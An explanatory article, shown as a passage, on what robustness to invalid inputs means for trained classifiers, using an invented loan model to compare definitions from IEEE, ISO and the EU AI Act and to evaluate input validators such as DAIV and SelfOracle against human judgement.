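# Robustness of machine-learning models to invalid inputs, and its links to adversarial attacks and concept drift

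## How a trained model receives inputs and what can go wrong with them

In engineering, a program is robust, roughly speaking, if it keeps working correctly when given invalid inputs or run under stress. The term is harder to apply in machine learning, where a training procedure derives the rule for turning inputs into answers from data, rather than a person writing it. The resulting program, called a trained model, usually accepts any input in the right format and always returns an answer, so it is unclear at first which inputs are invalid or what the correct behaviour on them would be. Two related subjects are adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input to make the model answer incorrectly, and concept drift, in which the right answers change over time and a model trained on the old ones becomes less accurate.

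### Supervised classification

Most research on testing such models concerns supervised learning, including around 120 of the 144 papers that Zhang, Harman and colleagues surveyed in *Machine Learning Testing* (2019). In supervised learning, the training data include the answers. Each record describes one object by its features, written X, which are measurable properties such as an applicant's income, and gives it a label, written Y, such as whether the applicant repaid a loan. A classifier is a function that takes X and returns one label from a short fixed list.

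*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A learning algorithm receives pairs (X, Y), drawn independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution, and returns a prediction rule. The rule is then given only the X from new pairs drawn from the same distribution and has to predict each Y.

That distribution is the joint distribution P(X, Y), which states how often each combination of features and label occurs. It splits into two factors:

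P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is how often each label occurs with a given kind of input. Every joint distribution can be split this way, so the split assumes nothing about the data, but it separates two questions that are easy to confuse, such as who applies for a loan and what happens to the people who do.

In this invented example, a lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay their loans. Half of the applicants have a low income, and 40% of them repay. The other half have a high income, and 95% of them repay. The model uses only the income stated on the application form. It treats any value under a cutoff as a low income and predicts default, and otherwise it predicts repayment.

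| Income group | Share of applicants, P(X) | Share who repay, P(Y\|X) | Prediction | Correct predictions, as a share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.40 | Default | 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.300 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.95 | Repayment | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 |

The model's accuracy, the share of applicants whose label it predicts correctly, is 0.775, the sum of the last column. Predicting repayment for everyone would give an accuracy of 0.675.

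The loan model predicts, for each income group, the outcome that is more common in that group. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the minimum error rule and illustrates it by guessing the sex of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on the shell. For each number of rings, the rule predicts whichever sex is in the majority, which means male up to eight rings and female from nine. It still makes many mistakes, because rings carry little information about sex. The loan model likewise gets 22.5% of applicants wrong, and no other rule that uses income group alone would get fewer wrong. Even a perfectly trained model makes errors on perfectly clean data, so a wrong answer does not by itself show that something was wrong with the input.

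### Loss

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but in many applications some mistakes are much more serious than others. A loss function can account for this by assigning a number to each pairing of a prediction with a true label. The zero-one loss assigns 0 to a right answer and 1 to a wrong one, so minimising it is the same as maximising accuracy. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm, so the alarm should go off whenever the probability of fire exceeds about one in 1,500, even though nearly all alarms at that probability will be false. In a more expensive house, the threshold should be lower.

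The same calculation applies to the loan model. Suppose the lender loses 1 by refusing a borrower who would have repaid, and c by lending to one who defaults. To minimize expected loss, the model should predict repayment for a group when the group's probability of repaying is at least c times its probability of defaulting. This condition is 0.95 ≥ 0.05c for high incomes, so c can be at most 19, and 0.40 ≥ 0.60c for low incomes, so c can be at most 2/3. The model's predictions are right when c is between 2/3 and 19. Above 19 the lender should refuse everyone, and below 2/3 it should refuse no one. The data are the same in all three cases, so whether the model works correctly depends partly on how someone chooses to weigh the two mistakes. The invented lender weighs them equally, so c is 1 and accuracy is a sufficient measure.

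### Held-out accuracy and what it assumes

The figure of 0.775 came from known probabilities, but a real lender has only past records. The lender wants to know the model's correctness, which Zhang and colleagues define as the probability that the model's label matches the true label on future data. Since future data are not available, developers usually set aside some of the labelled records, train the model on the rest, and use the set-aside records to simulate future data. The share of these records that the model labels correctly is its held-out accuracy.

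Accuracy on held-out records is a reliable estimate of a model's true accuracy only under conditions that are easy to violate. Each record is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability equal to the true accuracy. With 1,000 records and a true accuracy of 0.775, the measured value will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points, an error few lenders would mind. But the records must have played no part in choosing the model. Developers normally compare several candidates on a validation set and keep the one that scores best. That score tends to overstate the chosen model's accuracy, because part of its lead was luck. Developers therefore usually set aside a third portion of the data, the test set, which they are supposed to use only once.

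Seldin gives a bound that shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as developers choose among more rules. If they choose among M rules using n records, the probability that any of the rules has a true error rate at least ε above its measured one is at most M × e^(−2nε²). With 1,000 records and a gap of four percentage points, the bound is about 4% for one rule, but for a hundred rules it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The same problem arises when the rules come from different teams. When many research groups try their methods on the same public dataset and publish the best results, the field as a whole is making the selection. Seldin thinks many popular datasets are heavily overfitted for this reason, meaning that the winning rules fit the quirks of those particular records.

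All of this concerns sampling error, which more data can reduce. The other condition is that the held-out records must come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will meet in use, and no quantity of old records can establish that. Seldin says that every guarantee he derives for this kind of learning depends on this assumption, and that without it the measured error no longer represents the quantity of interest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likens the assumption to a contract between training and testing that deployment often breaks. A held-out accuracy of 77.5% would then still be a valid measurement for last year's applicants, but it may not apply to current ones.

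Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) write in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that there is no distribution shift when P(X) and P(Y|X) are both the same in use as in training. They consider shifts routine, and some arise while the training data is being collected. For example, people assembling a dataset of handwritten characters may discard the illegible ones. This removes more examples of some characters than others, because some are more often written illegibly, and the model still receives illegible characters in use. Other shifts occur because the world changes after training. A model that forecasts electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity fails as the climate changes and households adopt renewable energy.

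The model can also cause the change. Seldin gives the example of a program that predicts congestion on a network link. If operators reroute traffic because of its predictions, the predictions become false. A related problem is that a lender that acts on the loan model's output lends only to people with high incomes, so it never finds out which of the others would have repaid. The lender could not detect a change in the 40% from its own records.

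### Preconditions, and their absence

Ordinary software can guard against inputs it cannot handle by checking a precondition, a statement that must be true before a piece of code runs. Negative numbers have no real square root, so a square-root function for real numbers has the precondition that its argument is not negative. In the programming language Python, according to O'Reilly's *The math and cmath Modules*, asking the standard mathematics module for the square root of −1 raises an exception, an error that stops the program unless the code handles it. The companion module for complex numbers accepts the same request and returns the imaginary unit. Whether −1 is a valid input therefore depends on the task, and the precondition records which task the programmer had in mind.

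Even here, rejecting an invalid input is a design decision. In a message to Python's developers titled *math.sqrt(-1)*, Jansen (2004) reported that this call raised an error on a Linux machine but on a Mac returned "nan" ("not a number"), a special value for undefined results. He asked whether he should fix the difference or just document it. With either behaviour, the caller can tell that something went wrong. A worse design returns an ordinary value. For example, if a division routine returns 0 whenever the divisor is 0, a caller who receives 0 cannot tell whether the division failed or the correct answer was 0, as it is for 0 divided by 5.

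A classifier has this last design by default. The loan model can return only "default" or "repayment", both legitimate answers, so it has no output for an application that makes no sense. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast deep-learning systems, which are built from many-layered neural networks, with the square root. A deep-learning system receives its data as a grid of numbers called a tensor, and it accepts any tensor of the right shape. A network that classifies animals will therefore name an animal even when it is given a picture of a car.

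The shape of an input does get checked, if only because the arithmetic fails when the shape is wrong. A network that multiplies its input by a matrix with eight columns cannot process a record with seven numbers. *TorchLean* (2026), a project that expresses neural networks in the proof language Lean, cites evidence that shape faults are among the most common bugs in deep learning and often crash the program. It makes shape part of a tensor's type, so that a programmer cannot write down a network whose shapes disagree. If a lender's application table arrives without its income column, the crash alerts the lender within seconds. If the column is present but full of zeros, the shape is correct and the model issues its predictions as usual. Zhang and colleagues list data loss among the problems that tests before deployment cannot reproduce, so held-out testing would probably not have given warning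 either.

In *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) try to supply the missing precondition after a model has been trained. They begin with a neural network that predicts diabetes from eight features of a patient and is right 77% of the time. This figure is an average over patients, so a doctor cannot tell from it whether the prediction for a particular patient is right. The loan model's 77.5% is also an average, of 60% for low incomes and 95% for high incomes. Many classifiers report a confidence score with each label, but these scores are often poorly calibrated, so answers given with 90% confidence need not be right 90% of the time.

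DeepInfer uses the weakest precondition, a concept from program verification that means the least demanding condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. It starts from a condition on the network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating the condition each layer's inputs must satisfy, until it has a condition on every feature. It then sets a threshold based on the violations in validation data and checks new records against it. On 29 networks, violations and wrong predictions were strongly correlated (0.88).

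Violating one of these inferred conditions is a useful warning signal, but a weaker one than passing a negative number to the square-root function. Every negative number lacks a real square root, whereas a record that violates a condition is only more likely than others to be labelled wrongly. The conditions also come from the network's own weights, the numbers adjusted during training, rather than from a statement of what the network is for. A programmer who writes "the argument must not be negative" knows something about square roots independently of the code, and the diabetes network's weights provide no such independent knowledge.

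### Three troubles for the loan model

A model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay can fail without producing an error message. If a fault in the lender's database records a well-paid applicant's income as zero, the model receives an invalid input, treats the applicant as a low earner and predicts default. An applicant whose income is just under the cutoff can attack the model by adjusting the figure on the form until the prediction changes to repayment. Concept drift occurs if low-income borrowers begin to repay more often than they used to. Their applications look the same as before, and the model keeps predicting default.

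## What it means for a model to be robust

A common starting point is the glossary of software engineering terms from the IEEE, a professional body for electrical and electronics engineers. As Zhang and colleagues quote it, the glossary defines robustness as "the degree to which a system or component can function correctly" despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". *Robustness (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online guide to systems engineering, gives the same wording from a 2010 joint ISO, IEC and IEEE vocabulary, along with two alternatives. Jackson (2016) describes robustness as the strength to withstand external demands "without degradation or loss of functionality", and Brtis (2016) as the ability to resist losses of capability under adverse conditions. Neither alternative mentions correctness, so a trained model can satisfy both even if it performs poorly.

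### Robustness testing in software

Researchers on the Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University were the first to use the term "robustness testing". In the 1990s they tested operating systems through POSIX, a standard set of calls that programs use to request services from the system. They based their tests on the data types the calls accept, and some systems crashed completely. Researchers on PROTOS, a Finnish project, used the same term for security testing. Security specialists now often use the term "fuzzing", which originally meant feeding a program mostly random inputs to see whether it fails.

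A tester can recognise a crash as a failure without knowing the right answer. The loan model never crashes on a wrong income, so a tester can recognise a failure only by knowing which prediction was right. Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. Zhang and colleagues consider this problem especially severe in machine learning, because people build these models to answer questions that nobody has answered before.

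Aviation engineers work from written requirements instead. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, describes how the standard for airborne software, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), treats robustness. The standard defines it as the extent to which software continues to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. Developers have to specify how the software should behave in such cases, review the design and code to confirm that the protective mechanisms are there, and write test cases with, for example, invalid values, failed input data and overflowing timers. This process assumes that somebody can state the required behaviour. Delseny and colleagues point out that machine learning is attractive largely for functions that nobody can specify fully, such as detecting pedestrians, which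 makes the robustness of those functions hard to establish.

The IEEE definition must therefore be interpreted carefully when the system is a trained model. For a square-root function, functioning "correctly" can mean raising an error when the argument is negative. If a database lists a well-paid applicant's income as zero, a loan model's correct response could be to predict repayment, since the applicant will probably repay, or to make no prediction. Calling an input "invalid" requires deciding which inputs the task covers, and an income of zero is true for some applicants but an error for others. Measuring the "degree" of robustness requires choosing a particular change and a way to score its effect.

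### Accuracy before and after a change

Zhang and colleagues supply such a measurement. They keep "correctly" but replace invalid inputs with perturbations, which are changes to any component of a machine-learning system, including its data, the program that trains it and the software framework underneath. If E(S) is the correctness of a system S, meaning its probability of giving the right label, and δ(S) is the same system after a perturbation, then

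r = E(S) − E(δ(S))

A larger r means a less robust system, so the formula really measures the lack of robustness.

Suppose a database fault stores half of the high earners in the loan example, a quarter of all applicants, as low earners. The model now predicts that they will default, but only 5% of them do. The table compares this model with a constant model that predicts repayment for everyone. Each entry gives correct predictions as a share of all applicants.

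| Applicants | Share of applicants | Loan model, clean data | Loan model, faulty data | Always "repayment", clean or faulty data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.50 | 0.3000 | 0.3000 | 0.2000 |
| High income, stored correctly under the fault | 0.25 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 |
| High income, stored as low under the fault | 0.25 | 0.2375 | 0.0125 | 0.2375 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.775 | 0.550 | 0.675 |

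For the loan model, r is 0.775 − 0.55 = 0.225. For the constant model, r is 0, a perfect score, because it ignores income. The constant model is also more accurate while the fault lasts, but this depends on the size of the fault. If the database stores a fraction f of the high earners as low earners, the loan model's accuracy is 0.775 − 0.45f, which stays above the constant model's 0.675 until f reaches about 22%. The loan model therefore gets more applicants right unless f exceeds that level, even though it is less stable.

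Another constant model, which predicts default for everyone, shows more clearly that stability alone is not robustness. It is correct for 32.5% of applicants on both clean and faulty data, so its r is also 0. The loan model would do this badly only if the database stored every high earner as a low earner. Because r is a difference, it leaves out how well the model does on clean data, and so drops the requirement that the system function correctly in the first place. Jackson's and Brtis's definitions have the same gap, since a useless model has no capability to lose.

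A ratio of accuracies has the same problem as a difference. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) defines a robustness score as the accuracy under a perturbation divided by the accuracy on clean data. A tester can average this score over several perturbations. The loan model scores 0.55/0.775, or about 0.71, while both constant models score a perfect 1. Reporting the clean accuracy next to the difference or the ratio solves this problem.

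### Small changes to a single input

The formula for r is an average over a whole population of inputs. Much of the research on adversarial examples uses a stricter condition on individual inputs. Zhang and colleagues call a model h locally robust at an input x if the label is the same for every input close to x:

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change considered, and the double bars stand for a distance between two inputs. Common distances are the number of features that differ, the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any one feature.

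The loan model has only one feature, so the last two distances both equal the difference in income. Suppose the cutoff is 30,000 and the budget is 1,000. An applicant who states an income of 45,000 would get the same prediction anywhere between 44,000 and 46,000, so the model is locally robust at that point. It is not locally robust at 29,500, because the cutoff is only 500 away, which is within the budget.

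Global robustness extends the condition to every pair of inputs that differ by no more than the budget, and allows their outputs to differ by a small amount τ, so that h(x) − h(x′) ≤ τ. If default counts as 0 and repayment as 1, the loan model fails for every τ below 1, because some pair of nearby incomes always lies on opposite sides of the cutoff. Any other rule that assigns both labels also fails, so only constant models pass. The global condition makes more sense for a model that returns a score. If the predicted probability of repayment rises steadily from 0 to 1 over an income range of 20,000, a change of 1,000 can move it by at most 0.05.

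Neither condition uses the true label. If a low earner would repay but has an income far below the cutoff, the model's prediction is wrong but robust. Delseny and colleagues therefore distinguish a system's ability to perform its intended function on abnormal or unknown inputs from its coherence, which means giving equivalent responses to similar inputs. Testers can check coherence without knowing any true labels, which is probably much of its appeal.

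Coherence also depends on how similarity is measured. Delseny and colleagues stress that "small" has no meaning until an analyst picks a distance, and that a good distance is very difficult to design when inputs have many dimensions. Subtraction is an obvious way to compare two incomes, but there is no obvious way to compare two photographs, which may differ slightly in every pixel while showing the same scene.

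### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote's account of robustness includes all of these choices. Ben Braiek and Khomh take their definition from it, and *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robustness in European AI regulation, largely does the same. On this account, saying whether a model is robust requires naming four things. The target is whatever should remain stable, such as the model's accuracy. The modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how much the target may move. The target is robust to the modifier if no change in the domain, however improbable, moves the target by more than the tolerance.

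The table applies this to a data fault, an attack and a distribution shift. For the attack, suppose that a tenth of the low earners have incomes within 1,000 of the cutoff. Suppose also that 60% of this tenth will default, the same rate as in the rest of their group, and that all of these defaulters, and no one else, overstate their incomes.

| | Data fault | Attack | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy |
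| Modifier | Incomes in the database | Incomes on the form | Share of applicants with low incomes |
| Domain | Up to 20% of high earners stored as low earners | Overstatements of up to 1,000 | Any share from 50% to 60% |
| Tolerance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Largest loss | 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.035 |
| Robust? | No | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts depend on the entries above them. If the lender expects the fault to affect no more than 11% of high earners, the loss stays under 0.05 and the first verdict becomes "yes", even though the model hasn't changed.

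The choice of target matters just as much. The attack lowers accuracy by only three points, yet every attacker succeeds. The share of applicants who receive a loan and default rises from 2.5%, all of them high earners, to 5.5%. A lender that chose the rate of bad loans as its target would see it more than double.

Tamponi and colleagues call this the question of "robustness of what", and add that the measure of performance should reflect which errors do the most harm. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it blocks some acceptable videos. A system for detecting shoplifters may raise false alarms if that helps it catch most thieves. The data fault in the loan example can even appear to improve performance on one such measure. The model refuses 92% of the applicants who would default when the data is clean, and 96% when half the high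 earners appear as low earners, because it now refuses some high earners who would have defaulted. But the share of good borrowers it accepts falls from 70% to 35%.

The tolerance can limit how far performance may move or set a minimum level. In the table it limits how far accuracy may fall, and a model that always predicts default meets that limit for the data fault, just as it satisfies r = 0. Ben Braiek and Khomh's refined definition instead requires that changes in the domain not push performance below the level that the tolerance permits. With a minimum of 0.70, both constant models fail even on clean data, while the loan model passes as long as the database misrecords no more than about 17% of high earners. A minimum restores the word "correctly" to the definition, so robustness can mean the degree to which a model keeps working correctly under a stated range of changes to its inputs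 or conditions, within a stated tolerance.

### Robustness and generalization

Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is distinct from generalization, the ability of a model to do well on new data, and Ben Braiek and Khomh repeat the main steps of their argument. Held-out accuracy measures generalization in the usual sense, so generalization offers no guidance once the distribution changes. Robustness is a causal notion because it concerns how performance would respond if someone or something altered the inputs.

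One version of the loan model takes the applicant's income from the form, and another takes it from the employer's payroll records. As long as the two sources agree, both models make the same predictions, with a held-out accuracy of 77.5%. Once applicants start to overstate their incomes on the form, only the model that uses the form loses accuracy. Held-out testing on the old records could not have distinguished the two models, so generalization is not sufficient for robustness.

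Ben Braiek and Khomh also consider good performance on familiar data necessary for robustness, since a model that performs poorly on familiar data will most likely perform poorly on changed data too. This is sensible advice about which models to test, but the requirement doesn't follow from a definition that only limits how much performance changes, because the always-default model satisfies that definition. The requirement does follow if the tolerance sets a minimum level of performance and the domain includes the case of no change.

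Many researchers now use "generalization" more broadly, to include performance on data from other distributions. Ben Braiek and Khomh object that this broader notion doesn't specify which distributions the model should handle or how much of its original performance it should keep. This objection is weaker than the earlier argument, because a researcher could add both specifications. The result would be close to robustness with accuracy as the target, although robustness can also have a target other than performance, such as the prediction for one particular applicant.

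### Whether the concept is too wide

An account of robustness that fits faults, attacks and shifts equally well may do so because it has little content. A bridge is also robust to wind within some range and tolerance, but that does not show that bridges and loan models have anything important in common. The word's varied use in machine learning supports this concern. According to Tamponi and colleagues, researchers in computer vision alone have used "robustness" to mean raw accuracy on held-out test sets, performance across domains, coping with corrupted images and resistance to adversarial attacks. The remedies also differ. A lender can repair a faulty database, but has no errors to correct in honest applications from a changed population.

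The objection is right that the four slots don't identify a common cause. They also don't let anyone infer one kind of robustness from another. The loan model in the table tolerates the attack but fails under the fault, and with other numbers it would do the reverse. Only empirical evidence can show whether models that resist attacks also tend to resist faults or shifts.

The account is still useful for comparing claims. When one developer reports that a model is robust and another reports that it isn't, filling in the slots shows whether they disagree or only tested different changes. It also reveals claims that are too vague to test. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a model be "robust to dissimilar inputs", which doesn't specify the domain. A model may cope with several distributions within its field of application but fail entirely on inputs from an unrelated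 field.

### Definitions in standards and law

International standards for AI leave the domain open in a different way. ISO/IEC 25059, a standard on the quality of AI systems, defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its functional correctness "under any circumstances", as worded in arc42's online catalogue of software-quality terms. Tamponi and colleagues report nearly the same definition from ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report on neural networks that surveys assessment methods and imposes no requirements.

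Taken literally, the phrase describes no useful model. Even a model that always gives the same answer is protected only against changes to individual inputs. If the share of low earners rose from 50% to 80%, a model that always predicts repayment would be right for 51% of applicants instead of 67.5%. The word "degree" makes the definition more workable by allowing a system to be more or less robust, but someone still has to decide which circumstances to test.

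A draft of a later part of ISO/IEC's neural-network series defines "stability" separately, as the ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations of the input. This property is close to local robustness, and constant models have it.

Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. As Tamponi and colleagues observe, the article sets no metrics or thresholds. It leaves the technical detail to standards and directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

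The article also appears to divide the subject by the source of the problem. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies within a system or its environment, and states that developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It lists adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality among the threats that cybersecurity measures should address.

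The article does not explicitly exclude adversarial examples from robustness, and commentators use the word differently. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) follows the article's division in its table of duties, listing robustness to errors and faults under paragraph 4 and cybersecurity against adversarial and poisoning attacks under paragraph 5. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), discussing the same article, uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep operating as intended when people try to subvert its safeguards.

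For the loan model, which paragraph applies depends on the applicant's intentions. Someone who earns 29,500 and types 30,500 by accident has made the kind of error that paragraph 4 covers. Someone who does it on purpose seems to fall under paragraph 5, provided that an applicant can count as an unauthorised third party. The model receives the same number and makes the same prediction in both cases, so a single test with overstated incomes would be relevant to both paragraphs. Such a test would not reveal some other cybersecurity threats, such as the theft of a model, which Zhang and colleagues mention and which requires no wrong prediction.

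Lenders have some time before Article 15 applies to them. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moves the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems covered by EU product-safety law have until 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Both dates apply to the sections of the Act that contain Article 15.

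*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue for AI developers, defines robustness differently from both the AI Act and the IEEE. It includes adversarial examples because they reveal weaknesses in a model that matter even when nobody is attacking it. It also includes sensor noise and typing errors, which an application should normally handle without error. Inputs that no one would expect the application to process meaningfully belong to a separate risk area, which deals with intercepting them. Some of the invalid inputs central to the IEEE definition therefore fall outside robustness in this catalogue, and developers must specify which inputs the application is expected to process.

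## What counts as an invalid input to a learned model

Riccio and Tonella define an input to an image classifier as valid if a human expert can recognise it as belonging to the task's domain and confidently give it one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is therefore an invalid input to an animal classifier. A digitally altered image of a dog is still valid if people can see that it shows a dog, even if it resembles no real dog. Most adversarial images are valid too, because attackers usually change them too little for anyone to notice.

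A blurred digit is harder to classify as valid or invalid. An expert might be sure that it is a digit but not whether it is a 1 or a 7, and the definition doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. People also disagree about validity. When Riccio and Tonella showed artificial images of house numbers to pairs of people, the two agreed on whether an image was valid only about 73% of the time. Excluding every doubtful digit would make a test easier than the real task, since a post office also has to sort envelopes with bad handwriting.

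### Where human recognition fails

The definition works less well for tables, because a row of numbers only describes an object, while a photograph usually lets a person see it. If a clerk types an applicant's income of 81,000 as 18,000, a loan officer who reads the row sees an ordinary low earner, since nothing in the row shows that it is false. Someone would have to compare the row with a payslip to find the error.

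The definition also excludes accurate rows. In the loan example, 40% of low earners repay, so no expert can confidently label any one of them. On a strict reading, every correctly recorded low earner would be an invalid input. People can label photographs of animals without a model, but lenders use models because they don't know who will repay.

A definition that covers tabular data has to refer to the world as well as the input. An input is invalid if it lies outside the input domain, the set of inputs for which the task is defined, or if its recorded values misstate what they describe. For a model that assesses personal loans, an application from a company would be outside the domain, and an income with transposed digits would misstate what the applicant earns. The drawback of this definition is that nobody can apply it by looking at the input alone. If a fault lowered many incomes this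 way at once, the lender's records would look as though poorer people had started to apply, which is one reason data faults are easy to mistake for drift.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People often confuse validity with three other properties. An input is well-formed if it has the format that the program accepts. It is realistic if it looks like something that could occur. It is similar to the training data if inputs like it are reasonably common in the distribution those data came from. The table gives examples, some of them invented, of inputs that have some of these properties but not others.

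| Input | Well-formed | Valid | Realistic | Similar to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a car, given to an animal classifier | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Altered but recognisable dog | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Income of 81,000 recorded as 18,000 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| True income of 4,000,000, when nobody in the training data earned over 300,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| True income typed as "31 thousand" in a field that takes only digits | No | Yes | Yes | No |

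A program can check an input's format exactly and estimate how similar the input is to the training data. Automated validity checks rely mostly on that estimate, so they are likely to go wrong on the altered dog, the transposed income and the very high earner.

### How a validator works

A validator is a program that decides whether an input is valid before anyone uses or scores the model's answer. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduced a validator that later work calls DAIV, short for Distribution-Aware Input Validation. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which was originally a warning system for self-driving cars.

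Both can use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over much shorter lists of numbers. The decoder takes a list drawn from that distribution and tries to rebuild the image. Training adjusts both networks so that the rebuilt images resemble the originals, while keeping the distributions close to a standard normal one. The lists are too short for the networks to copy the image, so the networks have to rely on regularities in the training data, such as the black background that all the images in a set of handwritten digits share.

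The validator then passes each new image x through both networks and compares it with the rebuilt image x′. SelfOracle measures the reconstruction error as the average squared difference over all n pixel values:

d(x, x′) = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Suppose every training image has four pixels with the values (0, 1, 1, 0). The autoencoder might rebuild a new image of this kind as (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1), an error of 0.01. Given the unfamiliar image (1, 0, 0, 1), it might still produce something close to the training images, such as (0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3), for an error of 0.49. Any threshold between the two errors would accept the familiar image and reject the unfamiliar one.

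Valid and invalid inputs can produce similar errors, so the choice of threshold matters. DAIV chooses it using a second dataset to represent invalid inputs. For handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing, which are the same size as the digit images. DAIV's decoder gives a mean and a spread for every pixel, from which the validator calculates how probable the original image is. It tries many thresholds on this probability and keeps the one with the highest F-measure, a score that is high only if the threshold rejects few digits and accepts few pictures of clothing. The resulting threshold rejects under 2% of digits and accepts under 2% of clothing pictures, but invalid inputs in actual use may look nothing like clothing.

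SelfOracle needs no examples of invalid inputs. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that suits sums of squared errors, to the reconstruction errors on the training data. The tester then picks an acceptable false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the error with 1% of the area under the curve to its right. If the curve fits, this threshold controls how often the validator rejects ordinary inputs, but it doesn't show how many invalid inputs the validator will catch.

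A similar validator for the loan model would accept the transposed income, since many applicants in the training data earn about 18,000, but it would probably reject the applicant who really earns 4,000,000.

### Testing validators against people

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with human judgement on images from five test generators, which are programs that produce images a classifier gets wrong. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter the pixels of existing images. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter numbers inside a network that generates images. DeepJanus turns a digit into a set of curves and moves the points that control their shape.

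The three tasks were reading handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), reading house numbers in street photographs (SVHN), and sorting photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). Each generator made 100 images for each digit task, all meant to show a 5, and 20 for ImageNet, all meant to show a pizza. The researchers did not use DeepJanus on ImageNet because there was no good way to turn complex photographs into curves. They recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site, showed each image to two of them, and discarded it if they disagreed. This probably matters more than the assessors' lack of expertise, since it removes the borderline cases that would be hardest for a validator, while reading digits requires hardly any expertise.

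On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people about 78% of the time. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because people considered most of the images valid, so a validator that accepted everything would also agree with them often. The table below includes such a hypothetical validator and sums Riccio and Tonella's counts over all generators and tasks. Its percentages differ slightly from their average, which weights the three tasks equally.

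| Validator | Rejected, of 95 images people found invalid | Rejected, of 819 images people found valid | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 40 | 216 | 70% |
| SelfOracle | 29 | 107 | 81% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |

Accepting every image would have matched human judgement more often than either validator did, even though it would have caught no invalid images. Agreement is therefore a poor measure when most inputs are valid. Still, the validators caught fewer than half of the invalid images and rejected many more valid ones.

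The validators make these errors because they use similarity to the training data as a substitute for validity. DeepXplore often leaves traces of grey on the black background of a handwritten digit. People mostly ignored the grey, but the validators rejected about two thirds of these images. DeepJanus turned house numbers into black-and-white outlines. People found 61% of them valid, while SelfOracle accepted one and DAIV accepted none.

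On ImageNet the validators made the opposite mistake and accepted every image. Riccio and Tonella explain that the autoencoders had learned so many small visual features from this varied dataset that they could reconstruct almost anything. The validators therefore accepted even those Sinvad images that were incoherent patchworks of such features, in which people saw no real object.

Even a valid image can produce a wrong test result if altering it changes its correct label. The generators keep the label 5 for an altered image of a 5, so they count any other output from the classifier as an error. The human assessors judged that only about 38% of the valid house-number images still showed a 5, and 9% of those from Sinvad. If an image now shows a 1 and the classifier outputs "1", the test records a failure although the classifier is right. A validator can't detect this because an image of a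 1 is a valid input.

### Invalid tests and coverage

Invalid inputs can also make testing look more thorough than it is. Programmers often measure coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. For neural networks, a common equivalent is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set level on at least one test. Dola and colleagues examined tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third generator, DeepConcolic, on eight networks that read digits. Their validator classified an average of 42% of the tests as invalid, including every test from DeepConcolic.

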